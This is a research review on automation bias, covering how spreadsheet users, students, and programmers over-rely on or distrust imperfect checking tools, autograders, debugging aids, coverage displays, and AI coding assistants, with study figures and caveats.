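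| Average per person | No tool (20 people) | Tool (20) | Tool with warnings (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of nine | 5.60 | 4.05 | 6.26 |
| Correct formulas marked as faulty | 2.40 | 0.05 | 3.15 |
| Minutes spent | 11.28 | 6.39 | 10.85 |

People who had the tool without the warnings found significantly fewer faults than people with no tool (p = 0.023) and spent 43% less time. Almost all of them found exactly the four coloured faults, though their manual mentioned that there might be others.

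The difference is larger for the five faults that the tool did not colour. The 20 people with the tool marked a formula outside the coloured cells only nine times in total, so they found at most nine of a possible 100, or 9%. People without the tool found an average of 5.60 faults. At most four of those were faults the tool would have coloured, so they found an average of at least 1.60 of the other five, or 32%.

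People who used the tool therefore overlooked at least 91% of the faults it missed, but people without the tool also overlooked up to 68% of the same faults. The tool caused the difference in omission errors, which is at least 23 percentage points.

The tool probably helped the weakest users. Scores in the group without it varied so widely (a standard deviation of 2.78) that some members must have found fewer than four faults, while almost everyone with the tool found four. But the tool also seems to have lowered the scores of people who would have found six or more on their own.

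The participants do not seem to have realized that their results were incomplete. Afterwards, those without the warnings strongly agreed that the tool had helped them locate "all faulty cells", although on average they had missed more than half. They also found the task easier than the other groups did. Experience with spreadsheets made little difference. Among people with more than a year of Excel experience, those who used the tool without the warnings found an average of 4.14 faults, while those who had no tool found 6.10.

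### What the warnings changed

Warned participants found, on average, 2.21 more faults than those who had only the tool, a large and statistically significant difference. They spent about four and a half minutes longer, or roughly two minutes for each additional fault. The extra work was worthwhile if an undetected fault in the cost estimate would cause more than a few minutes of trouble.

The warnings also led people to mark more correct formulas as faulty, an average of 3.15 compared with 0.05 without warnings. About 42% of the additional marks were on faulty formulas. If people had chosen the additional cells at random, the figure would have been 11%, because 5 of the 46 uncoloured formulas were faulty. People must therefore have examined the formulas, but most of their additional marks were wrong.

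Mukhtar and colleagues point out that a user who rechecks a correct formula loses only time, unless they "repair" it and create a new fault. Nobody edited formulas in the experiment, so it can't show how often this would happen.

Less experienced users may account for part of the increase. Among people with more than a year of Excel experience, the warned group marked an average of 2.53 correct formulas as faulty, about the same as the 2.60 in the group without a tool. The warned group also found an average of 7.07 faults, compared with 6.10 in the group without a tool. These comparisons are tentative because they cover only 38 people in three groups.

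The manual had already mentioned the tool's limits, so the warnings added little new information. They differed from the manual mainly in their timing and in requiring a response. After the final message, 57% of the warned group went back to the spreadsheet. The others may have ignored it, or they may have searched thoroughly from the start because of the first warning. Everyone in the group received both messages, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

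Similar instructions had little effect in Skitka's flight simulations. One likely reason for the difference is that an event in the simulator was over within seconds, whereas a spreadsheet user who gets a reminder at the end can still go back and find the faulty formulas the tool missed.

Participants already said they understood why the tool had coloured certain cells. Adding explanations to only those cells would not give them a reason to look at the others.

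Even with the warnings, people with the tool did not clearly do better than people without it. The difference between 6.26 and 5.60 faults was not statistically significant, and the two groups spent about the same time. With around 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### How far the result applies

Mukhtar and colleagues deliberately made the tool perform poorly because they wanted to know what people do about faults that a checker misses. A checker that missed one fault in nine would have left far fewer faults to overlook. Misses are common in practice, though. The researchers cite an experiment by Aurigemma and Panko in which human inspectors detected errors much better than spreadsheet programs' automatic inspection functions.

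The comparison group was also unusually careful, because the researchers had told everyone to look for faults. People at work are often overconfident about their spreadsheets and may never inspect them closely. For someone who would otherwise check nothing, a tool that finds four out of nine faults is a considerable improvement, but it does harm when it replaces a search the person would have made anyway.

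Every coloured cell was faulty, so the experiment measured omission errors but not commission errors, and participants never saw the tool raise a false alarm. A few false alarms might have made them examine the whole spreadsheet more carefully, or led them to ignore the tool, as people did with the statistical model whose errors they had seen.

All the results come from one spreadsheet with 50 formulas, only 12 of which were distinct. The faults the tool coloured were also slightly easier to find, judging by the group without the tool. This difference can't explain why tool users found fewer faults overall, but it may explain some of the gap between coloured and uncoloured faults within each group.

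The participants were crowd workers who were paid £7 regardless of how many faults they found, and they would not have to use the cost estimate, so they lost nothing by stopping early. But the people without a tool were in the same position and worked almost twice as long, so low stakes alone don't explain the result. Low stakes may have made tool users more willing to stop at the tool's list of coloured cells, and people who are responsible for a budget might search further.

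Each person used the tool only once, for about ten minutes on average, so nobody had time to learn which faults it tended to miss or saw enough warnings to start dismissing them without reading. Mukhtar and colleagues expect that too many prompts would eventually distract and annoy users, but they leave open how often a tool should show prompts.

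## Do students notice when an autograder or tutoring system is wrong?

Students may use the same autograder every week for a whole course, whereas the participants in the spreadsheet experiment used their checker only once. Students get to know the autograder well enough to complain about it, but they still overlook most of the mistakes it makes in their favour. When Li and colleagues interviewed students about wrong answers that a grader had marked right, the students recognised only about a third as wrong. They were much quicker to dispute marks that went against them, including many that were correct.

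### Where the feedback comes from

Most autograders for programming assignments run the student's program on inputs the instructor chose and compare the results with the expected ones. The program passes if they match, so the autograder misses any fault that the tests don't trigger. For example, a function that searches a list for its largest number, but starts with zero as the largest so far, fails only when all the numbers are negative. The autograder misses this fault if no test uses such a list. False alarms can come from tests that are too strict, such as one that requires wording the assignment never specified.

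Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, studied a grader that marked short English descriptions of Python code in an introductory course at the University of Illinois. The grader was a statistical model that gave words and pairs of neighbouring words positive or negative weights, based on hand-marked answers from an earlier semester. An answer passed if its weights added up to a high enough total.

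This method mostly ignores sentence structure. An early "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer without lowering its score, so a wrong answer can pass. A correct description can fail because it contains two conflicting words, as in "returns whether x is odd or even", or an unusual phrase, such as "largest variable" for "largest number". The grader failed 10% of right answers and passed 15% of wrong ones. It made about as many mistakes as teaching assistants with average experience.

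A next-step hint suggests a single change to an unfinished program. In *iSnap*, Marwan and Price describe how such hints are produced in a programming environment of the same name, where beginners assemble programs from blocks. After every edit, an algorithm compares the student's program with a database of correct solutions and picks the one the student has made the most progress towards. It then works out which blocks the student would have to add, move or delete to reach that solution, and offers one of these changes as a hint. If no solution in the database follows the student's plan, the hint may lead the student away from that plan.

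Over-reliance is harder to measure for hints than for marks because it is often hard to say whether a hint is wrong. In a dissertation also called *iSnap*, Price (2018) compared the algorithm's suggestions with those of two human tutors for 51 real help requests. The tutors gave identical advice for only 15 requests. The algorithm found about half of the changes a tutor considered most useful, but only about a third of its suggestions matched a tutor's.

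In *A Multicriteria Evaluation for Data-Driven Programming Feedback Systems*, Shabrina, Marwan and colleagues (2022) examined a tutoring system they had built into iSnap for the Squiral assignment. Students in this assignment write a program that draws a square spiral. An algorithm extracted seven features that recurred in earlier students' correct solutions, and experts turned them into four goals. The system checks for these features after every edit. A goal turns green when all its features are present and red when one of them disappears.

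The system never checks whether the program draws a spiral. One goal is that the drawing loop runs the correct number of times, but the system only checks for one loop inside another and ignores the numbers in them, so it often marked this goal complete when the numbers were wrong. Overall, 76% of its verdicts were right, but when it gave a verdict on an incomplete goal, it marked the goal complete 39% of the time. The 39% excludes the many moments when a goal was incomplete and the system left it unmarked.

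### When a wrong answer gets a pass

Li and colleagues studied students at the same university who used a similar grader, which was about 87% accurate. The students described pieces of Python code in plain English. After each answer they saw a mark, some model answers and sometimes a diagram of the code, so they could check the mark. To produce enough errors, the researchers switched the grader off for four questions, passing every answer to two of them and failing every answer to the other two.

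The students then answered slightly altered versions of the same questions without feedback. In most of these versions, the researchers had reversed an operator, for example from "<" to ">". The final analysis covers 36 students who took part through an online survey and 29 through interviews.

| Answer and mark | Judged own answer correctly: survey | Judged own answer correctly: interviews | Follow-up answer right: survey | Follow-up answer right: interviews |
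|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, marked right | 100% | 98.04% | 77.19% | 78.43% |
| Wrong, marked wrong | 77.27% | 68.09% | 31.82% | 37.23% |
| Wrong, marked right (miss) | 3.85% | 32.00% | 9.62% | 28.00% |
| Right, marked wrong (false alarm) | 52.63% | 78.37% | 31.58% | 72.97% |

The 3.85% figure (2 of 52 cases) probably understates how often survey participants noticed errors. They could indicate that they had noticed an error only by clicking a report button, and 17 of the 36 later admitted that they had not reported every error they saw. With those 17 students excluded, the researchers' statistical model gives a recognition rate of about 20%. The button also distorts the figures for answers that were correctly marked wrong, because a student who paid no attention and clicked nothing counted as agreeing with the mark.

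Interviewees had to say whether they thought their answer was right, so their figures are easier to interpret. They accepted 68% of undeserved passes but only 22% of undeserved fails. They disputed 32% of the fails they deserved, but just one of 51 deserved passes. They mostly accepted the mark when it confirmed their answer. If they had simply deferred to the machine, they would have accepted undeserved fails as readily as undeserved passes. The study had no human grader for comparison, so it can't show whether a pass from a teaching assistant would have had the same effect.

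The effect on learning is harder to establish because the researchers could control how an answer was marked but not whether it was wrong. They therefore ran a quasi-experiment, which compares naturally occurring cases instead of assigning people to them at random. They compared wrong answers that passed with those that failed, and adjusted for differences among students and among questions, question order and students' confidence.

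After these adjustments, an undeserved pass lowered the chance of a correct follow-up answer from 37.2% to 16.3% in the survey and from 40.3% to 28.8% in the interviews. Unmeasured differences could still explain part of this drop. The follow-up also took place in the same session, so it didn't measure what students remembered weeks later.

One of the two causes Li and colleagues found was that students read less after a pass. In the survey, students spent an average of 4.8 seconds on the feedback, and an undeserved pass cut that by an estimated 1.4 seconds. One interviewee said that without the model answers, "I would have been like, 'Okay, sweet, I'm right.'" Interviewees described similar habits with their homework.

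The other was a reluctance to reverse a pass. Among interviewees who spent the same time on the feedback, the odds of recognising a wrong answer were about a quarter as high after a pass as after a fail. Many read the model answers and called their own answer "similar", although it described the code incorrectly. Others had the right idea but had put it too vaguely for the course's standards, and thought the difference unimportant. The pass seems to have changed how they read the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a similar effect, in which people look at contradicting information without taking it in.

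Among interviewees whose wrong answers were marked correct, the odds of answering the follow-up question correctly were 2.7 times as high for those who realised they were wrong as for those who did not. Students who got the follow-up question wrong usually repeated their mistake or made further ones.

*Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that students struggled to judge ChatGPT's feedback on programs unless both the feedback and the code were simple.

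### When the student can see the result

Students are better at catching undeserved praise when their program visibly fails. Shabrina, Marwan and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Data-driven Positive Programming Feedback*, examined every edit 27 students made in the Squiral assignment. Three students had four green goals while their programs still could not draw a spiral, and all three ignored the goals and kept working until the program was right.

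Seven others had four green goals and a program that drew the correct shape but contained a logical mistake, and all seven submitted it. Such a mistake may not show in the drawing. For example, a loop that should run "rotations × 4" times draws the same spiral if it runs "size × size" times when the size is 10 and there are 25 rotations, because both products are 100. With other numbers, the spiral would be wrong.

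Shabrina and colleagues take this as a sign that the students relied heavily on the goals. The evidence is weak because the students' program did what the assignment asked, so they might have stopped at that point anyway. The study also had no comparison group without the goals.

The opposite error, in which the system fails to recognize correct work, is more telling. One student, called Azure in the study, had a fully correct program after 2 minutes and 24 seconds. It used a different kind of "turn" block from the one in earlier students' solutions, so the fourth goal did not turn green. Azure worked for another 12 minutes, broke the program, repaired it and submitted an equally correct version, with the goal still unmarked. Another student kept working for 36 minutes after reaching a correct solution.

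In these cases, students gave more weight to a missing green light than to a correct program. That fits the definition of automation bias, although a student could also have reasonably assumed that they would lose points for an unmarked goal.

The system probably did more good than harm. Of the 27 students, 25 finished with a program that drew the spiral. Two of them had given up on the assignment after 17 or 18 minutes without the goals, and solved it once they had the goals. But this was their second attempt, so practice may have helped too.

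### Why stronger students caught fewer errors

Li and colleagues found no sign that undeserved passes do most harm to weaker students, although they had expected this because weaker students have more to learn. Survey participants who expected an A in the course recognised about 18% of their undeserved passes, compared with 28% for those who expected a B or C. Accuracy on the follow-up questions also fell further for students expecting an A (from 45% to 19%) than for those expecting a B or C (from 24% to 11%).

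Both groups lost a little over half of their right answers, so the larger absolute drop among stronger students mostly reflects their higher starting point. That doesn't explain the difference in recognition, but Li and colleagues suggest that stronger students felt more confident in their answers and so found a pass easier to believe.

Such confidence is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. If a student answers 80% of questions correctly, only 4% of their passes are undeserved, compared with 20% for a student who answers 40% correctly. The stronger student therefore has much less reason to check a pass. In the experiment, however, the researchers had arranged for so many errors that nearly half of all passes were undeserved, so a habit that may have worked well in class misled students.

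One interviewee, who answered every question wrongly, admitted not knowing enough to tell whether the grader was correct, and agreed with it by default. This student also gained little from the model answers. Among students who recognised an undeserved pass, the weaker ones were less likely to get the follow-up question right. Reminding students to check the grader would do little for those who can't learn from the feedback after checking it.

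### Why distrust does not protect students

The students in the study by Hsu and colleagues did not trust their grader much. The researchers asked 70 of them to estimate how often it was right and compared their estimates with its actual performance.

| Chance that… | Students' average estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| a right answer gets a fail (false alarm) | 48% | 10% |
| a wrong answer gets a pass (miss) | 17% | 15% |
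| an answer with a fail is really wrong | 55% | 94% |
| an answer with a pass is really right | 85% | 76% |

Students thought nearly half of all fails were mistakes, when only 6% were. They also slightly underestimated the share of passes that were undeserved, which was almost a quarter. The actual figures imply that only about 35% of all answers were right, so even a modest rate of missed errors produced many undeserved passes.

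The average estimate for misses looks accurate, but 19 of the 22 interviewees had never considered that the grader might pass a wrong answer until the interviewers raised it. Only one remembered it happening. Overall, 90% of the students believed that false alarms were more common than misses, although the reverse was true.

A student who feels sure of an answer and gets a fail has a reason to look for the grader's mistake. Complaints on the course forum also made false alarms seem frequent. Hsu and colleagues add that students may mistake deserved fails for false alarms, which would explain why some reported "frequent" false alarms from a grader that rarely made any. In later interviews, students disputed about a third of their deserved fails, which supports this explanation. Nothing draws attention to an undeserved pass, so students can overestimate a tool's error rate and still accept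 the errors that benefit them.

The course's rules treated the two errors differently as well. Students could appeal a fail, and after exams the staff re-marked every answer the grader had failed. They also looked for undeserved passes to measure the miss rate, but never took the points away. The instructor had set the grader to pass doubtful answers, believing that false alarms did more harm. Because students complain about false alarms but not misses, an instructor who relies on complaints will tend to allow more misses.

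For homework, Li and colleagues recommend the opposite setting, because misses harmed learning more than false alarms did. A false alarm, meaning an undeserved fail, still lowered the estimated chance of a right follow-up answer from 67.0% to 36.3% in the survey, but had no significant effect in the interviews.

Most wrong follow-up answers after a false alarm (a correct answer marked wrong) came from poor rewording, not from misunderstanding the code. One student read the model answers after a false alarm, concluded that the words "from list x" were unnecessary, and left such details out of the follow-up answer, which was then too vague to be correct. Interviewees may have avoided the harm because they had to explain how they interpreted the feedback. Only 19 survey cases involved a false alarm, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

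### Believing a tool or using it to avoid work

A student can also rely on a grader without believing it is accurate. Four of Hsu and colleagues' interviewees tried to memorise model answers or keywords from the homework in case the same questions came up again. One wrote long answers to include as many keywords as possible, not knowing that longer answers usually scored lower. These students wanted the grader to pass them, whether or not they trusted it.

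Using a grader to avoid thinking has different causes from over-trust. Someone who believes a wrong mark has a false idea of how good the answer is, and may start checking after learning the grader's true error rate. A student who is avoiding thinking may already know that rate, and will change only if thinking becomes easier or avoiding it has worse consequences. The two behaviours can look the same in a record of clicks and submissions.

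Researchers noticed the problem early on in tutoring systems that offer a sequence of hints. The early hints point to the difficulty or explain a principle, and the final one tells the student exactly what to do. Aleven and Koedinger described students who click through to the final hint and copy it. Baker and others call this "gaming the system", a term that also covers rapid guessing. A student who copies the final hint may be right to trust it, since it normally gives a correct step, but loses the chance to work that step out.

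Other students avoid hints when they need them. Marwan and Price, drawing on Aleven and Koedinger's work, report that both habits are associated with poorer learning. This doesn't show that the habits cause poorer learning, because students who are already struggling may be more likely to copy hints.

Hint quality affects how willing students are to ask for help. Price examined hint requests from an introductory course with 68 students. Those who got better hints at the start of an assignment asked for more later in it, while those who got poor ones were less likely to ask again, even if they were struggling. Early hint quality was also related to possible abuse of hints.

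These are correlations, and a student with an unusual program may both receive worse hints and prefer to work alone. But they fit the experiments in which people abandoned a statistical model after seeing it make a mistake. Students can usually tell when a hint is poor, because they have to act on it and may see that it doesn't fit their program. Many students never asked for a hint, and some told Price that they wanted to solve the problem on their own. Quality also matters for feedback from language models. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026), the effect of generated test cases depended on whether they were valid.

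Marwan and Price changed the hints to discourage copying. The newer version of iSnap offers a hint when it detects that a student is struggling, explains the reason for the hint, and asks the student to explain it too. In a classroom experiment over several weeks, students with these hints did better on in-class assignments than students without hints, and worked more efficiently on homework. The hints did not significantly improve or harm learning.

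### Making careless submissions expensive

Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity*, tried to discourage students from relying on an autograder. Students in their third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia worked in pairs on a large program, which the autograder checked with 42 tests. Many pairs made a small change, submitted it and waited to see whether their grade went up, instead of writing their own tests. A limit of one grade report every 12 hours had not stopped them.

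In the following semester, the instructors introduced a regression penalty. Whenever a team's grade fell from one submission to the next, the team permanently lost half of the difference. For example, a team whose grade fell from 89% to 87% lost one point and could earn a final grade of at most 99%. The instructors did not penalize each team's largest drop.

| | Without the penalty (163 teams) | With the penalty (137 teams) |
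|---|---|---|
| Submissions per team | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Submissions that lowered the grade | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Teams whose grade fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Mean grade | 92% | 82% |

The drop in submissions may be smaller than it looks. In the earlier semester, students also uploaded code to share it with their partners, and the researchers could not separate these uploads from requests for a grade. When the researchers introduced the penalty, they also removed the 12-hour limit, stopped giving marks for how much of the program the students' own tests covered, and supplied basic tests that students could run before submitting. The two groups also took the course in different semesters, so the comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect.

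The students' comments suggest that the penalty changed how they worked. Of the 241 who answered a question about it, 163 said they had become more careful and 83 said they had tested their own code more. One wrote that in earlier courses, "I would just make changes and test using the autograder". But the researchers could not assess the quality of the new tests, because many students didn't upload their tests once these no longer earned marks.

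About 20% of the students mentioned stress, though some of them still approved of the penalty. Twelve teams said they had stopped at 90–95% because another submission seemed too risky, even though none had used its free fall. Another team waited so long that it missed the deadline.

The median grade hardly changed, so the ten-point fall in the mean must come largely from teams with low grades. The penalties averaged only 1.45 points. Even if the twelve cautious teams lost ten points each and the late team lost everything, these losses and the penalties together would account for only about three of the ten points. Baniassad and colleagues conjecture that the earlier grades were too high because students could keep adjusting their programs until they passed. If they are right, some weaker teams had relied on the autograder to get through the assignment and did not manage to replace it with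 their own tests.

Frequent use of an autograder is not a problem in itself. *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025), an observational study at five community colleges, found that students who looked at the feedback between two submissions were more likely to improve their score on the second. A penalty that makes students submit less also gives them less of this feedback. A team with an undeservedly high grade then has no direct reason to doubt the grade, since another submission could only put it at risk. The team would find the mistake only if its own tests happened to cover what the grader's 42 tests had missed.

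## Did professional programmers over-trust earlier debugging and testing tools?

Professional programmers can check a tool in ways that students and spreadsheet users often can't, such as reading the code, running it on other inputs and pausing it to inspect its values. In studies of tools that predate language models, some programmers lost patience with tools that raised false alarms, and some failed to notice what a tool had left out.

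### Testing with coloured code

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs during its tests. A coverage display colours code that has run differently from code that hasn't, much as What You See Is What You Test colours cell borders.

Lawrance, Clarke and colleagues (2005), in *How well do professional developers test with code coverage visualizations?*, studied a coloured display of code coverage in a commercial programming environment. *How Developers Engineer Test Cases* (2021) summarises their finding that, among 30 experienced developers, those with the colours wrote about as many tests as those without, and their tests were about as effective. Even some of the more experienced developers used counterproductive strategies, such as deleting tests that failed.

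Coverage displays can change how much people test. When a project at the Swiss National Bank introduced one, senior and junior developers both increased their coverage and wrote more tests of error handling. The effect lasted longer among the juniors.

Professionals don't always judge their own testing well. *How Developers Engineer Test Cases* cites a study that monitored 416 developers for about five months. The developers estimated they spent half their time on testing, but they actually spent a quarter. In the paper's own study, researchers observed 13 developers as they tested short text-handling methods, then checked the tests against mutants, which are copies of a program with one small, deliberate fault. One mutant had "pads < 0" where the original had "pads <= 0", so the two differed only when the value was zero. Five developers reached 100% coverage without a test for that case,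 and none of them noticed the gap, including one who had 14 years of experience and finished faster than anyone else.

These developers may not have been overconfident. Many ended with remarks such as "I guess I am done" because they had no clear rule for when to stop, and full coverage is not a good rule.

### Why coverage can look like correctness

Coverage shows that a line ran, but not that it produced the right result. Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of £100 or more, but the programmer has written "more than 100". Tests with orders of £50 and £200 pass with 100% line coverage, yet a customer who spends exactly £100 pays £10 too much. If the programmer also forgot to handle refunds, the coverage report wouldn't reveal it, because the report only marks lines that exist.

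The evidence on how well coverage predicts test quality is mixed. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) cites an experiment by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and detection of planted faults after controlling for the number of tests. It also cites work that found a significant correlation between coverage and detection of real faults. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage and faults reported after release in 100 open-source Java projects.

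Many professionals know the limits of code coverage. The developers in *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021), an industrial case study, used coverage to find untested code but had very little confidence in it as a measure of whether code worked. But developers can know this in general without knowing which test is missing. Those in the study said they would have written more or better tests if the reports had highlighted "pseudo-tested" methods, which run during the tests but can be removed without making any test fail.

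A mutant that passes every test reveals a missing check, even in fully covered code. Developers at Google wrote more tests as they saw more mutants, according to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021). But in *How relative novices make sense of code coverage and mutation-based feedback*, some students found mutation-based feedback so demanding that they went back to working on coverage.

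In another experiment at Google, described in *Productive Coverage*, Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues (2024) hid the colours in about 29,000 randomly chosen code reviews, in which a colleague checks a change before it joins the shared code. Coverage increased no more in reviews with the colours than in those without, although it usually started so high that it had little room to rise. In the great majority of reviews, where nobody opened the detailed coverage logs, reviewers actively worked for a median of 584 seconds with the colours and 658 seconds without.

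The colours may have saved reviewers from working out which lines had tests, or led them to read covered lines less carefully. Ivanković and colleagues compared coverage and time in this experiment but did not compare how many faults reviewers missed, so the result fits both explanations.

### More tests without more faults found

Some tools, such as EvoSuite for Java, write the tests themselves. EvoSuite tries many sets of inputs and keeps those that run more of the program's branches. It then adds assertions, which state the result each test expects. EvoSuite has no description of what the program should do, so it takes the expected results from what the program currently does. In the shop example, it could run an order of £100, get £100 back and record that as the expected result. The test would pass while the program was wrong and fail once somebody fixed it. The user therefore has to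 check every assertion against the program's intended behaviour.

Fraser, Staats and colleagues ran two experiments with 97 people in total for *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (2015). Participants wrote tests for Java classes (self-contained parts of a program), either by hand or with help from EvoSuite, a tool that generates tests automatically. In the first experiment, each class had five planted faults. EvoSuite raised coverage by up to 300%, but its users found no more faults than people who worked by hand.

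EvoSuite did not measurably reduce the number of faults its users found, unlike the spreadsheet checker, which led people to overlook faults. EvoSuite users spent most of their time analysing the generated tests, so they weren't simply accepting them. Judged by coverage, they would still have appeared to test far better than the other group. The experiments provide little evidence about experienced professionals, since 44 of the 49 participants in the first came from a university computer science department.

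### Lists of suspicious lines

Other tools help with debugging by ranking the lines of a program by how likely they are to contain the fault. *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* gives the underlying idea: code that runs mostly when the program fails is more suspicious than code that runs mostly when it works. Tarantula, a well-known method, turns this into a score:

suspiciousness = (f/F) ÷ (f/F + p/P)

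Here F and P are the numbers of failing and passing runs, and f and p are the numbers of those runs that execute the line. Suppose a Tetris game goes wrong whenever a player rotates a square block, which happens in two of ten recorded games.

| Line | Failing games that run it (of 2) | Passing games that run it (of 8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty line, used only to rotate squares | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
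| Correct line, used to rotate any block | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Correct line, used to draw the board | 2 | 8 | 0.50 |

Correct lines that run in the same games as the faulty one get the same score, so the faulty line isn't always ranked first. False alarms are unavoidable with this method. If one line in a list of ten is faulty, the other nine are false alarms.

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) gave Tarantula's lists to graduate students, several of whom had worked in industry. The students had 30 minutes for each of two faults, one in Tetris and a harder one in NanoXML, a library that reads structured text files. In the main experiment, 24 students used the list for one fault and ordinary debugging tools for the other.

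The list made no significant difference to the average time taken to find either fault. Among the ten students who solved both tasks, those with the list took an average of 8 minutes 51 seconds to find the Tetris fault, and those without it took 14 minutes 28 seconds. But Parnin and Orso selected these students by their results, so the comparison is weaker than one between the original groups.

Most students jumped around the ranked list, looking for lines that fitted their own idea of the cause. Only those who solved neither task went through it almost in order. Parnin and Orso then split ten further students into two groups and changed the position of the faulty lines in the list for only one group. The two groups' times did not differ significantly.

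A correct suggestion often failed to help because people didn't recognise it. Of the ten students known to have clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped using the tool there. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. With NanoXML, where the fault was ranked 83rd, several students said they had abandoned the list because it contained too many false alarms.

The list may still have improved some repairs. Several students without it stopped the square from jumping by changing the general rotation code but left the underlying fault in place. Nobody who used the list to repair the fault did this.

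### Better lists and professional users

In *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016) objected that such experiments had used students, small programs and old tools. They recruited 36 professionals with three to four years' experience and gave each four real faults from programs of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. They made up lists of ten lines of code instead of running an actual tool. The "accurate" lists had the fault in the first five places, and the "mediocre" lists had it in places six to ten.

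| | Accurate list | Mediocre list | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired, out of 48 | 47 | 45 | 37 |
| Average minutes per successful repair | 11.4 | 16.4 | 26.5 |

Both lists led to significantly faster repairs. The average times may understate the benefit because they exclude failed attempts, most of which occurred without a list.

The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. A list of ten lines that always includes the fault is much more useful than one with the fault in 83rd place. Parnin and Orso also described each failure to their participants, who could search the Tetris code for words such as "rotation". The professionals received only tests that passed or failed, so they had fewer clues besides the list.

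Almost all the professionals with a list used it as a set of places to check. They set breakpoints on the first few suggestions to pause the program at those lines, then ran the failing test and inspected the values. About three quarters went through the first five suggestions in order, but only a third kept to the order through the sixth. Some lost confidence at that point. One user of a mediocre list wrote, "I don't use the tool anymore", although the fault was always in the second half of that list. This user relied on the tool too little, but had a reasonable motive after checking several correct lines without finding the fault.

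Every list contained the fault, so the experiment couldn't show what professionals do when a tool misses it altogether. The professionals could also see from a failing test that they hadn't finished, whereas the spreadsheet users had no such signal.

### When the tool proposes a repair

Automatic repair tools change the code itself, usually until all the tests pass. Such a patch can still be wrong, for the same reason that fully covered code can be. A wrong line in a ranked list wastes a few minutes, but a wrong patch also suggests an explanation of the fault, which may steer people away from the right one.

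### Warnings that developers ignore

Static analysis tools examine code without running it and warn about likely faults. Ignoring these warnings can be sensible. If a warning takes five minutes to investigate and one in ten is right, a developer spends an average of 50 minutes to find each real fault. That is worthwhile for a fault that could expose customers' data, but not for one that misaligns a button. A developer who stops reading the warnings will miss the serious faults as well as the trivial ones.

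Developers face a similar choice with coverage checks. Many projects use a service that marks a proposed change as failing if coverage drops below a set level. In *Running a Red Light*, Sterk, Wessel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 279 engineers whose projects used one such service, Codecov. More than 80% said they ignored a failing check at least sometimes. Yet respondents ranked the failing check as by far the strongest incentive to improve coverage.

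The 80% figure doesn't show how many of the ignored checks pointed to a real problem, so it can't be read as a rate of under-reliance. A check can fail even when testing has not got worse. If tests cover 90 of a program's 100 lines and a developer deletes 20 covered lines that nobody needs, coverage falls from 90% to 87.5%. Overriding the check in that case is calibrated trust, though it may not be if the developer overrides it because a deadline is close.

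### How false alarms affected trust

As with the autograder, a false alarm is easy to notice, but a missed bug can go unnoticed until the program fails, perhaps months later and for someone else. Experience probably teaches professionals to doubt warnings more readily than full test coverage or passing tests.

The evidence for too little trust is also somewhat stronger. In both experiments with ranked lists, some people abandoned the list because of false alarms, in at least one case when it could still have helped. The clearest sign of too much trust among experienced developers is that five of them missed the boundary test, but they might have missed it without a coverage display too. None of these experiments gave professionals a fault-finding tool that missed some of the faults, like the one in the spreadsheet experiment, so they don't show how well training protects against omission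 errors. Fewer false alarms would probably make developers more willing to read warnings, but would not help them find faults that the tool doesn't flag.

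## How often do programmers accept wrong answers from coding assistants?

Earlier tools flagged suspicious code or tested it, but a coding assistant writes code, so the programmer has to judge an answer and not just a warning. In one small experiment with ChatGPT, people overlooked wrong programming answers 39% of the time. Few other studies give a comparable figure, because most measure how good the finished code was, how people behaved or how long they took, and don't count the wrong outputs that people saw and accepted.

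### Early experiments on security

The first controlled experiments tested whether Codex, an OpenAI language model that powered early versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, led people to write insecure code. Such code is easy to accept by mistake because it often works normally until someone attacks it.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks. Thirty-three could put requests to a Codex assistant in a separate window, and the other 14 worked without it. Both groups could search the web and had up to two hours.

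| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, the assistant often built the database command by joining pieces of text, including the name a user typed in. An attacker could type part of a command instead of a name, and the database would run it. Testing the code with an ordinary name would not reveal this weakness. Among people with the assistant, 36% left it in their code, compared with 7% of the others (p = 0.041).

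Some participants checked whether the assistant's code worked but not whether it was secure. On the signing task, one person fixed a missing import in the generated code, wrote tests that didn't cover security, saw them pass and submitted an insecure solution.

The overall effect is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. In the smaller group, one person's result changes the percentage by seven points. When Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks and adjusted for security training, programming experience and student status, the assistant's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

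On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assistant group, those who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more. On the file task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure answers. Over-trust could explain this, but so could differences in knowledge, because someone who understands file security is more likely both to write a secure answer and to notice that the assistant's version is unsafe.

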